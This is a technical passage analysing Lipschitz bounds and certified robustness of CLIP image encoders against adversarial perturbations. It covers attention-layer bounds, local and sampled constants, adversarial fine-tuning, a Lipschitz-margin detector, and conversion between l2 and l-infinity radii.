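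A second argument is that valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a continuously differentiable function is always Lipschitz on a closed, bounded and convex set. Kim and colleagues point this out for attention with bounded inputs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020) derive finite estimates for attention by assuming that tokens lie in a bounded set, and refer to Kim and colleagues for the case without that assumption.

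Neither argument gives a value for the Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues stress that we can know a function is Lipschitz without knowing how large its constant is, and that a very large constant is no help. For a robustness certificate, a constant of a million is in practice little better than no constant.

### How large the bounds on attention are

Castin and colleagues prove an explicit bound for one attention head with $n$ tokens, each of length at most R:

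$$L \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|_2 \left(\|A\|_2^2\, R^4 (4n+1) + n\right)^{1/2}.$$

For large R, the bound grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens.

These figures use invented weights, with A and V both equal to the identity matrix, so both norms are 1. For the 50 tokens of ViT-B/32, the bound is 27 if tokens have length at most 1, and about 18,900 if their length can reach 27.7. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller squares and has 197 tokens, which raises the bound to about 37,400 at the same maximum length of 27.7. All three bounds are for a single head. For several heads, Castin and colleagues use a result of Kim and colleagues that adds up the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

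A constant of 18,900 would make the certificate vacuous. Even if every other step in the encoder had a constant of 1, the radius in the running example would be 0.0000045. Changing a single value by one level is a change of 0.0039, about 870 times that radius.

Even the tightest bound over the same ball of tokens would give too small a radius to be useful. In a version of the worked case with 50 tokens, one is at zero and the other 49 are divided between two points on opposite sides of it, each 27.7 away. The slope at the zero token is about 750, so the true constant of this invented layer lies between 750 and 18,900. At 750, the radius would be 0.00011, about one thirty-fifth of a one-level change to one value. A smaller constant would require proof that valid images never produce token arrangements like this one.

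The square root of $n$ comes from the case where all $n$ tokens put their whole attention on the same token. If V is the identity, all $n$ outputs are copies of that token, so moving it by $h$ moves each output by $h$, and the total change has l2 length $\sqrt{n}\,h$. Castin and colleagues prove that, when V is the identity and $n$ is not enormous, the Lipschitz constant on the ball is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, which is 3.5 for 50 tokens and 7 for 197. If all the tokens are identical, the slope is only 1.

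The growth with R comes from unusual arrangements of tokens. Castin and colleagues show that as almost any fixed arrangement is scaled up, the slope eventually settles at no more than about $\|V\|_2\sqrt{n}$, because each token ends up giving nearly all its attention to one other token and small movements no longer change which one. The exceptions are arrangements where two or more tokens tie for the most attention, as in the worked case. These have probability zero under random sampling, but a global constant must cover them and all arrangements near them.

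Castin and colleagues derive another bound from earlier work. It does not depend on the number of tokens, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|_2 R^2}$, so for the invented layer with tokens of length 27.7 it has more than 600 digits. They call this bound over-pessimistic for practical cases.

Luo and colleagues review two more bounds. One, by Hu and colleagues (2024), multiplies the square of the input's norm by a factor of $n(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That factor is 2,550 for 50 tokens and 39,006 for 197. The other, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), depends on the attention weights at the particular input, through the derivative of the softmax. It can be much smaller where each token attends almost entirely to one other, because the softmax is nearly flat there. But those weights change with the image, so a certificate would need limits on them for every image within the radius.

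On real text, the local slope of attention layers usually grows more slowly with the number of tokens than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed this slope for the language models BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In most of their tests, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 50 to 197 tokens would multiply the slope by 1.4, compared with 2 for square-root growth. On tokens designed to make the slope large, it grew with the square root, as the theory allows. In pretrained GPT-2, the slope on ordinary text sometimes grew even faster, apparently because the lengths of the token vectors after normalisation changed with the length of the text.

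These experiments make it plausible that CLIP's attention layers are also much smoother on photographs than the bounds suggest, but they do not establish it. The models tested process text, and their slopes were measured only on particular passages. An attacker can also choose an image unlike ordinary photographs, and the constructed tokens show that attention can be much steeper on unusual inputs.

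### CLIP's ResNet encoders

The argument from layer normalisation does not apply to the ResNet versions of CLIP. Their image encoders consist mostly of convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. After training, batch normalisation multiplies by stored numbers instead of dividing by the spread of the current input, so all of these steps are Lipschitz on all inputs. But OpenAI replaced the usual final averaging step with attention pooling, which has no layer normalisation before it in the code.

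In the smallest ResNet model, the convolutions produce feature vectors at 49 positions in the image. Attention pooling appends their average as a 50th token, adds a position vector to each token, applies attention and keeps only the output at the average token. The copies of this code in two software libraries, IQA-PyTorch and Backprop, do not normalise the features before applying attention.

The worked case fits this design because the average of $t$ and $-t$ is 0. If two features have these values and both increase by a small amount $h$, the average token moves to $h$ and the pooled output moves by about $(1 + 2t^2/3)h$. The two features together have moved by $\sqrt{2}\,h$, so the slope is about 48 at $t = 10$ and grows without limit as $t$ increases.

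CLIP's real features come out of a ReLU, so they cannot be negative, but this alone does not remove the problem. Each feature vector has 2,048 channels. One channel could determine the query, with an average value at which the query and its bias cancel. Another could determine the keys and outputs, with a value of 0 at some positions and $2t$ at others. The slope would then still grow with $t^2$, even though none of these values is negative. The theorem does not establish whether OpenAI's trained weights and convolutions permit such a combination.

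For valid images, the ResNet encoder's raw output still has a finite Lipschitz constant, because bounded pixel values keep the features that reach the attention pooling bounded. But the limit on the size of those features depends on the weights of every earlier layer, whereas in the vision transformer it depends only on the parameters of a single layer normalisation. Kim and colleagues describe this difficulty for networks with several attention layers, where each layer receives inputs from a different bounded set that depends on the parameters of the layers before it.

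### What can be claimed about a deployed encoder

Raw attention is not globally Lipschitz, but the defensible claim about a deployed CLIP encoder is only that no small, proved Lipschitz constant is available. Kim et al. and Castin et al. derive Lipschitz bounds for attention layers, but neither paper gives a constant for a complete CLIP encoder.

A theorem's assumption that the encoder is L-Lipschitz can therefore hold for the raw output of the vision transformer.

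Even a proved Lipschitz constant would apply only to the exact function that CLIP's code approximates. On a graphics card, the code rounds the image and most of the weights to 16-bit numbers, so its output changes in small jumps rather than continuously. A strict certificate would therefore have to subtract the possible rounding error from the margin before dividing by L.

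## Upper bounds, local constants and sampled estimates

The raw output of CLIP's vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but calculating a certified radius requires a numerical value for L. Any value at or above the true constant gives a correct radius, while a lower value can give one that is too large. If the true constant in the running example were 20, the radius would be 0.0042. Using 40 would halve the radius, which would still be correct. Using 5 would give 0.017, and some perturbations of that size might change the prediction.

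A robustness certificate requires a proved upper bound on L. Measurements give only lower bounds, which can show that an assumed value is too low. If a theorem assumes that L is 5, and someone finds two images whose embeddings are 8 times as far apart as their pixels, the theorem does not apply to that encoder. Measurements cannot show that 5 is high enough, because an untested pair of images might have a larger ratio.

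| Where the number comes from | Relation to the true constant | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Product of proved layer constants | At or above it | Certify |
| Proof covering a ball around one image | At or above the local constant | Certify, up to the ball's radius |
| Slope at one point | At or below it | Refute an assumed L |
| Largest slope in a sample of points | At or below it | Refute an assumed L |
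| Embedding movement in an attack, divided by the perturbation's length | At or below it | Refute an assumed L |
| Maximum extrapolated from a sample | Could be either | Neither |

### Multiplying layer constants

The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the encoder's steps. ViT-B/32 has 24 residual connections, each of which contributes a factor of 1 plus the constant of the part it bypasses. If every bypassed part had a constant of 10, each factor would be 11, and

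$$11^{24} \approx 10^{25}.$$

The certified radius in the running example would then be about $10^{-26}$, which is valid but too small to be useful. Even if every bypassed part had a constant of 1, the product would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Keeping the product down to 20 would require each bypassed part to have a constant of about 0.13.

The bounds from the previous section are far larger than 10. Layer normalisation can have a slope of 316, and the bound for one attention head with invented weights was 18,900. Multiplying these gives a bound of about 6 million for each attention part, and multiplying the bounds for 12 such parts gives about $10^{81}$.

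The product is so large because it is the constant the network would have if each layer's steepest direction fed into the steepest direction of the next. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. But together the two layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With twelve such pairs in sequence, the product grows to $10^{24}$ while the true constant is still 1.

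*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a similar gap for a network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each. The layer product was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, while the slope at the centre of the region studied was 0.0015. The slope at one point is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the region, so the network could be much steeper elsewhere. Close to the centre, however, their method proves an upper bound near 0.0015, so the layer product is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times too large there.

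### Exact constants and tighter bounds

If every layer were linear, the network's Lipschitz constant would be the spectral norm of the product of its weight matrices. With ReLU activations, the network acts as a different linear map for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the maps that allowed inputs can produce. A network with only 100 neurons has up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$, and it is hard to tell which of them can occur.

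Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) describes the exact local constant, taken over a small ball of inputs, as intractable too. These results don't rule out a good upper bound for a particular network. A further complication for CLIP's vision transformer is that the slope of QuickGELU varies continuously, so there is no finite list of slope patterns to check.

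Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, gives much tighter bounds than the layer product. LipSDP, a method from 2019, starts from the fact that when the input to a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. If the input changes by $\Delta v$ and the output by $\Delta\phi$, then

$$\Delta\phi\,(\Delta\phi - \Delta v) \le 0.$$

There is one such inequality for every neuron. The solver searches for non-negative multipliers for which the weighted sum of these inequalities proves that the network's output moves at most L times as far as its input. Any such multipliers make L a valid upper bound, and the solver tries to make L as small as possible. Because the proof covers all the layers together, the bound can be smaller when one layer shrinks a direction that another has stretched.

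LipSDP becomes too slow for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani replace its single large problem with one small problem per layer, and pass a matrix from each layer to the next to keep track of how the layers interact. The running time then grows linearly with depth.

The algorithm also makes the bound local by restricting the network's inputs to a ball. Before handling a layer, it bounds the range of each neuron's input over that ball, which narrows the range of slopes the neuron can have. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope between 0.01 and 0.07 instead of between 0 and 1. On the 30-layer network, the proved bound fell by many orders of magnitude as the radius of the ball shrank from 5 to 1/3125.

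The largest networks in Xu and Sivaranjani's timing tests had 70 layers of up to 120 neurons, or about a million weights, and took five numbers as input. The image encoder of ViT-B/32 has about 88 million weights and takes 150,528 numbers. The encoder's layers are also an obstacle, because the method handles only layers that multiply by a fixed matrix and then apply a function to each coordinate separately. Attention multiplies tokens by one another, and layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its values, so neither fits. Xu and Sivaranjani leave even convolutional and residual networks to future work.

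Han and Kim describe two methods that do handle convolutions, Fast-Lip and RecurJac. Both work through the layers to bound every Jacobian the network could have inside the ball. The bounds become loose at unstable neurons, which are ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative depending on the perturbation. Branch-and-bound methods treat the two cases separately, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unstable neurons. Han and Kim instead replace some unstable ReLUs with linear functions and fine-tune the altered network. They trained networks of up to 17 million parameters on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. CLIP's encoder and input images are much larger, and the method changes the network it certifies.

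### Constants that hold near one image

A local constant certifies only as far as the ball on which someone proved it. Let $\rho$ be the radius of that ball and $r_{\text{loc}}$ the radius that the usual formula gives with the local constant. A perturbation must be shorter than $\rho$ for the constant to apply, and shorter than $r_{\text{loc}}$ for the prediction to be safe, so the certified radius is

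$$r = \min(\rho,\; r_{\text{loc}}).$$

A larger ball raises the limit $\rho$ but can include steeper regions, so the local constant never falls as the ball grows, and $r_{\text{loc}}$ never rises. The table shows this trade-off in the running example, using invented local constants.

| Radius ρ of the ball | Local constant | Radius from the formula | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
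| 0.02 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |

The smallest ball has the smallest constant, but it does not give the best certificate. Of the four, the ball of radius 0.02 does.

Xu and Sivaranjani used a penalty on slopes to train a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, whose layer product was 236. They computed local bounds on eight balls around each of 20 MNIST images, with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256. The certified radii from the local bounds were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the layer product.

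Automatic differentiation can compute an encoder's slope at the image itself, even for a full CLIP model. Under the same rule, however, this slope certifies only a radius of zero, because it is the local constant for a ball of radius zero. If the slope in the running example were 0.5, the formula would give a radius of 0.17, but that radius would not be certified because the encoder might be far steeper a short distance from the image.

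### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

Weng and colleagues used statistics to estimate the largest slope in a ball from the slopes at random points, and called the resulting robustness score CLEVER. The slopes are those of the gap between two class scores, so for CLIP the estimated constant would already include the distance between the text vectors.

To compute the score for one image and one rival class, Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, calculate the gradient of the gap at each point and record the largest gradient norm. They repeat this 500 times. In extreme value theory, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can converge only to a distribution from one of three families, if it converges at all. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution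 to the 500 recorded maxima and use its upper end to estimate the local constant. The CLEVER score is the gap divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

The score isn't a certificate because the fitted upper end may be below the true maximum. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found that the data for almost all the images they examined were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution. But the test used only sampled points, so it can't detect a steep region that every sample missed. If such a region filled one billionth of the ball, there would be a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 random points missed it. An attacker who follows gradients instead of sampling at random could still find it.

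When Weng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the l2 CLEVER score was larger than the perturbation of a successful attack for 25% of images when the attack aimed for the least likely class. For those images, the score would have been false as a certified radius. The figure was 4% for two other networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues note that the score was only slightly larger than the attack in these cases, and they present it as an estimate. Han and Kim, however, list CLEVER among attempts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local constant, although its estimate can be above or below the true constant. The largest gradient norm in the sample would be a lower bound.

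Liu and colleagues report sampled Lipschitz constants for the two steps of their defence's loop: about 1.4 for the step that adjusts the text embeddings, and about 1.0 for the step that adjusts the image embedding while the pixels stay fixed. Neither number measures how fast CLIP's image embedding changes with the pixels.

They estimate a constant of around $10^{-4}$ for the two steps together, while the product of the separate estimates is 1.4, another sign of how loose products can be. Their proof that the loop converges assumes a constant below 1 over every embedding the loop can reach, but they measured it only on particular runs.

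### Attacks as tests of an assumed constant

A successful attack gives a lower bound on L, because the embedding must have moved far enough for some class $j$ to overtake the predicted class $y$:

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{g_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2}.$$

In the running example, the prediction changes at an l2 distance of 0.02. L must therefore be at least 4.2, so no theorem that assumes L = 1 applies to the encoder.

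Papers on CLIP usually report something less specific, such as a change of prediction within an l-infinity budget of 1/255. The l2 length of that perturbation could be as large as 1.52, so the attack implies only that L is at least 0.056, which is compatible with L = 1. Papers would have to report the l2 lengths of their perturbations to establish a higher lower bound. If the input norm is l-infinity instead, the same attack implies that the constant is at least 21.6.

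The lower bound on L that a successful attack proves also depends on the margin. If the margin in the running example were 0.001 instead of 0.06, a successful attack at distance 0.02 would prove only that L is at least 0.07. A model can be easy to attack because its embedding changes quickly with the input or because its margins are small, and the collapse of plain CLIP's accuracy under attack is not enough to distinguish the two.

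Measuring how far an attack moved the embedding gives a better lower bound on L. If the embedding moved by 0.5 under the perturbation of length 0.02, L would be at least 25, whatever the margin was. An attack designed to move the embedding as far as possible, regardless of the predicted class, is a more direct way to search for a large ratio of embedding movement to perturbation length.

### What adversarial fine-tuning changes

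Adversarial fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on images that an attack has altered. TeCoA trains CLIP's image encoder to match an altered image with the text embedding of its correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, trains the encoder to keep its output on an altered image close to the original CLIP's output on the clean image.

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with unmodified CLIP. They fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet for five epochs against a two-step attack at 1/255, then tested them against a ten-step attack, also at 1/255. Caltech101, the other benchmark in the table, contains photographs of 101 kinds of object. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

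| Benchmark | Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Unmodified CLIP | 59.69% | 1.15% | 2% |
| ImageNet | TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% | 54% |
| ImageNet | FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% | 29% |
| Caltech101 | Unmodified CLIP | 85.66% | 14.67% | 17% |
| Caltech101 | TeCoA | 71.68% | 55.51% | 77% |
| Caltech101 | FARE | 80.95% | 50.74% | 63% |

Fine-tuning makes CLIP much less sensitive to this attack. TeCoA keeps more of its accuracy than FARE does, but its clean accuracy is lower.

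None of these figures gives an upper bound on L. The training reduces errors from perturbations the attack finds, but it does not limit the encoder's weights or its slope elsewhere, so the layer product could even increase.

A network that is less sensitive to attacks can also have a smaller proved constant. In another MNIST experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani's slope-penalised network had smaller proved local bounds than a network trained in the ordinary way, and it failed less often under attack at every perturbation size they tried. But they could compute those bounds because the networks were small. A fine-tuned CLIP encoder still uses attention and layer normalisation, so it is just as hard to certify as the original.

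### A detector built on local estimates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use Lipschitz constants to detect attacks. Their system rejects images it flags as adversarial instead of classifying them. They aim to prove that it rejects every successful attack within a stated l2 budget $\varepsilon$, even if it also rejects some clean images.

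Write $q(x)$ for the gap between the two highest scores on image $x$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction, then

$$q(x) + q(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where L is the constant of the whole score vector. The perturbation has to use up the original class's lead before another class can build one, so the altered image can have only a small lead of its own. The detector doesn't know the clean image $x$, but $q(x)$ can't be negative. It can therefore catch every successful attack by refusing all images whose lead is below $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. This is the same as refusing every image whose certified radius is below $\varepsilon$, so the clean images it refuses are exactly those that L is unable to certify.

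Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection:

1. **Fully certified.** Someone has proved a global constant, and the detector provably refuses every successful attack within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they use SortNet, a network built to have a constant of 1. The detector refuses all successful attacks, along with 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5.
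2. **Conditionally certified.** The detector replaces L with a local estimate $L'$. The proof covers an adversarial image only if $L'$ is large enough for that image.
3. **Empirical.** The detector refuses the adversarial image, but the condition for the proof does not hold.

Ordinary pretrained networks have no usable global constant, so only the second and third levels apply to them. In the simpler of the two detectors for such networks, a ten-step attack starts from the received image $z$ and searches within distance $\varepsilon$ for a point $z'$ where the score of the predicted class falls behind. With $q$ now measuring the lead of the class predicted for $z$, which can be negative at $z'$, the estimate and the test are

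$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{refuse if } \; q(z)+q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon.$$

Substituting the first formula into the second cancels the Lipschitz estimate and reduces the test to $q(z') \le 0$. The detector rejects an image exactly when its own attack makes another class score at least as high as the originally predicted one. This test is sensible because, if $z$ is adversarial, the clean image lies within $\varepsilon$ of it and has a different prediction, so a perfect search would always succeed, although a ten-step search may fail.

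The second detector also moves the image in the direction that increases its lead and measures the distance moved, because images near a decision boundary tend to move further. The table gives its results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The ViT-B/16 is a standard ImageNet classifier with pretrained weights from PyTorch, not a CLIP encoder.

| Network | l2 budget | Attacks refused | Clean images refused | Attacks meeting the condition |
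|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 72.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

On VGG16, the simpler detector gives similar results. On ViT-B/16, it refuses 97% to 98% of attacks, and 35% to 59% meet its condition.

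The last column gives a much weaker guarantee than a certified radius. Checking the condition requires the clean image, which the experimenters have because they made the attack, but someone who receives an image from a stranger does not. The condition also applies to only one adversarial image at a time. When it holds, the detector is guaranteed to refuse that image, which the experimenters can also see by running the detector. The guarantee does not cover other perturbations of the same clean image, for which the detector would compute a new $L'$. The 63.0% for ViT-B/16 is therefore the share of Zhang and colleagues' attacks that meet the condition, not the share of images that are safe from every attack within the budget.

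For the simpler detector, whether the condition holds depends mainly on how well the search worked. If the attacker used the full budget, the condition holds when the search finds a point where another class leads by at least as much as the original class did on the clean image. The clean image is such a point, so a perfect search would always satisfy the condition.

An attacker who knows about the detector can make the search harder by pushing the image as far as possible into the wrong class. Against this attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, the second detector still rejected every adversarial image, but the fraction meeting the condition fell from 75.0% to 8.5%. A more thorough search raised that fraction to 77.5%. On ImageNet at the same budget, the simpler detector let through 12.6% of the successful adversarial images.

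## Converting guarantees between the l2 and l-infinity norms

The radii calculated so far are in the l2 norm, but researchers mostly attack CLIP within l-infinity budgets such as 1/255. To tell whether a certificate covers such an attack, we must convert either the radius or the budget to the other norm, which can change its value by a factor of 388 at CLIP's usual resolution.

### Balls and cubes

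For any perturbation $\delta$ of an image with $d$ pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The squared l2 norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the sum of the squares of its $d$ values. The largest of these squares is $\|\delta\|_\infty^2$, so the sum is at least $\|\delta\|_\infty^2$ and at most $d\,\|\delta\|_\infty^2$. Taking square roots gives $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$. The first inequality is an equality when only one value changes, and the second when every value changes by the same amount.

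The perturbations with l2 norm below $r$ form a ball, and those with l-infinity norm below $r$ form a cube that extends $r$ from its centre along every axis. The first inequality puts the ball of radius $r$ inside the cube of half-width $r$. The second puts the cube of half-width $r/\sqrt{d}$ inside the ball of radius $r$, with its corners on the ball's surface. A certificate for one shape also covers any shape that fits inside it, so

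- an l2 radius of $r$ gives an l-infinity radius of $r/\sqrt{d}$;
- an l-infinity radius of $r$ gives an l2 radius of $r$, with no gain.

The second result uses the largest ball that fits inside the cube, even though the cube's corners are $\sqrt{d}\,r$ from its centre. A ball with a radius greater than $r$ would extend past the cube's faces and include a change of more than $r$ to a single value, which the l-infinity certificate does not cover.

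Neither conversion can be improved without knowing more about the model. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 does not allow a better conversion, because every value can still move by up to 0.5 in at least one direction. Every image therefore has a valid perturbation that moves all its values up or down by the same small amount, which is the worst case for the first conversion.

### The factor at CLIP's resolution

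The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is proportional to the side length of the image. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

| Image size | d | √d | l2 radius needed to cover 1/255 | l2 radius needed to cover 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.52 | 6.09 |
| 336 by 336 | 338,688 | 582 | 2.28 | 9.13 |

For 224 by 224 images, an l2 radius of 0.5 becomes an l-infinity radius of $0.5/388 = 0.0013$, or 0.33/255. The running example's l2 radius of 0.085 at L = 1 becomes about 0.056/255. Covering all l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 requires an l2 radius of 6.09. To reach that radius with the running example's margin, the encoder's Lipschitz constant would have to be 0.014 or less.

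A Lipschitz constant as small as 0.014 is possible because the distances between images are large. An all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart in l2, so this constant allows their embeddings to be up to 5.4 apart, which is more than the maximum distance of 2 between any two embeddings. A constant of 1 is therefore a weaker restriction than it appears for inputs of this size.

The common error is to carry an l2 radius over to l-infinity unchanged. In the running example, this would turn 0.085 into an l-infinity radius of about 22/255, which is 388 times what the proof supports. An l2 ball of radius $r$ covers almost none of the cube in which each pixel value can change by up to $r$. A random perturbation from that cube has an l2 norm close to $r\sqrt{d/3}$, which is $224r$ at this resolution.

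Writing an l2 radius as a fraction of 255 makes it easier to mistake for an l-infinity budget. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certify ImageNet classifiers through randomized smoothing and report a certified accuracy of 56% at an l2 radius of 127/255. This looks like an l-infinity budget of 127 levels, but it converts to a third of one level. The largest l2 radius in their ImageNet results is 3.5, where 17% of images still have a certificate. It converts to an l-infinity radius of 2.3/255, which does not cover a budget of 4/255.

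An l-infinity radius below 1/255 covers no change that an ordinary image file can record, but the l2 certificate it was converted from can still be useful. An l2 radius of 0.5 covers one-level changes to any 16,256 values, about a tenth of the image, or a 100-level change to any single value. If an attacker can alter only $k$ of the values, $\sqrt{k}$ replaces $\sqrt{d}$ in the conversion. In the running example, confining the attacker to a 32 by 32 patch raises the l-infinity radius from 0.056/255 to 0.39/255.

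### Converting the constant instead of the radius

The same factor relates Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues write $K_{p\to q}$ for a constant that measures input changes in the l_p norm and output changes in the l_q norm, a notation they call non-standard in mathematics but useful for certified robustness. The L of the earlier sections is $K_{2\to 2}$. For any encoder,

$$K_{2\to 2} \;\le\; K_{\infty\to 2} \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,K_{2\to 2}.$$

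The l2 and l-infinity Lipschitz constants differ only in how they measure the distance between two images. For images with $d$ pixel values, the l-infinity distance is at most the l2 distance and at least $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it. Because the input distance is the denominator in the Lipschitz ratio, the l-infinity constant is at least the l2 constant and at most $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. Functions can reach either bound. On images with four pixel values, the sum of the values has an l2 constant of 2 and an l-infinity constant of 4, which is $\sqrt{4}$ times as large. A function that returns the value of one pixel has a constant of 1 in both norms.

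Suppose someone knows only $K_{2\to 2}$ and wants an l-infinity radius. They can put the converted constant into the radius formula:

$$r_\infty(x) = \min_{j\neq y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\sqrt{d}\,K_{2\to 2}\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2} = \frac{r(x)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the same l-infinity radius as calculating the l2 radius and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$. In the running example, a constant of 1 becomes 388, and $0.06/(388 \times 0.707)$ is 0.00022, the same as $0.085/388$. Doing both counts the factor twice and gives 0.00000056, which is a valid radius but 388 times smaller than necessary. This mistake is easy to make when a theorem's constant already refers to l-infinity inputs.

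| Input norm of the constant L | Norm of the radius | What to divide the gap by |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | L × text distance |
| l2 | l-infinity | √d × L × text distance |
| l-infinity | l-infinity | L × text distance |
| l-infinity | l2 | L × text distance |

The last row follows from the left-hand inequality above, which implies that a constant for l-infinity inputs is also a valid, though possibly very loose, upper bound for l2 inputs.

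"Text distance" in the table is the l2 distance between two text vectors, which is right only if the constant also uses l2 for embeddings. The local constant that Han and Kim analyse uses l-infinity for both inputs and outputs. If an encoder had such a constant $L$ for its embedding, a perturbation of l-infinity size $\varepsilon$ could move each coordinate by at most $L\varepsilon$. The gap could then shrink by at most $L\varepsilon$ times the l1 distance between the text vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 coordinates, so two text vectors 0.707 apart in l2 can be as much as 16 apart in l1. Using 0.707 instead of the l1 distance would overstate the radius by a factor of up to 22.6.

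People convert from l2 partly because $K_{\infty\to 2}$ is hard to compute even for a single linear layer. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, then $K_{2\to 2}$ is the spectral norm of $W$, which standard algorithms compute quickly. $K_{\infty\to 2}$ is the largest l2 norm of $Ws$ over all vectors $s$ whose entries are 1 or −1. A $d$-dimensional input has $2^d$ such vectors, and finding the maximum is NP-hard in general.

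An l2 certificate needs a radius of at least 6.09 to cover the l-infinity cube with budget 4/255. A local Lipschitz constant proved on an l2 ball would need a ball at least that large, much of which lies outside the cube. Bounding $K_{2\to 2}$ on the cube itself is enough, because any two points in the cube then satisfy the Lipschitz inequality and no perturbation in it has l2 norm above 6.09. The constant on the cube can be much smaller than the one on the ball, since the ball also includes large changes to a few pixels.

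### How much the conversion loses

A direct l-infinity analysis might give a radius much larger than $r/\sqrt{d}$. To see when, suppose the gap between the predicted class and one rival is a linear function of the pixels, with gradient $\nabla g$. A perturbation of l2 length $r$ lowers the gap the most by moving straight against the gradient, which lowers it by $r\|\nabla g\|_2$. With an l-infinity budget of $r$, the best attack moves every pixel value by $r$ in whichever direction hurts, and the gap falls by $r\|\nabla g\|_1$. The exact radii are therefore

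$$r_2 = \frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty = \frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|_1}.$$

Weng and colleagues prove that the same pairing holds for nonlinear classifiers, with the largest l1 norm of the gradient replacing the largest l2 norm when the radius is measured in l-infinity.

Converting $r_2$ gives $g/(\sqrt{d}\,\|\nabla g\|_2)$. The direct radius is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\|\nabla g\|_2}{\|\nabla g\|_1},$$

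which is 1 if all the entries of the gradient have the same size and $\sqrt{d}$ if only one entry is nonzero. If the entries resemble independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, their average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. The l1 norm is then about $0.8\,d\,s$ and the l2 norm about $\sqrt{d}\,s$, so the two exact radii differ by a factor of $0.8\sqrt{d}$. Conversion assumes $\sqrt{d}$. For such a gradient, a direct analysis gains only about 25%.

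The table applies this to the running example with L = 1 and assumes that the gap is linear with a gradient of l2 norm 0.707. The converted radius is 0.056/255 in every row.

| Gradient of the gap | l1 norm | Exact l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size at every value | 274 | 0.056/255 |
| Gaussian over the whole image | 219 | 0.070/255 |
| Gaussian over 1% of the values, zero elsewhere | 21.9 | 0.70/255 |
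| A single nonzero value | 0.707 | 21.6/255 |

For a dense gradient, most of the factor of 388 reflects a real difference between the two kinds of attack, which a better proof technique cannot remove. Changing all 150,528 values at once is far more powerful than changing a few by the same amount. A direct analysis would help much only for an encoder that responds to a small part of the image for each decision.

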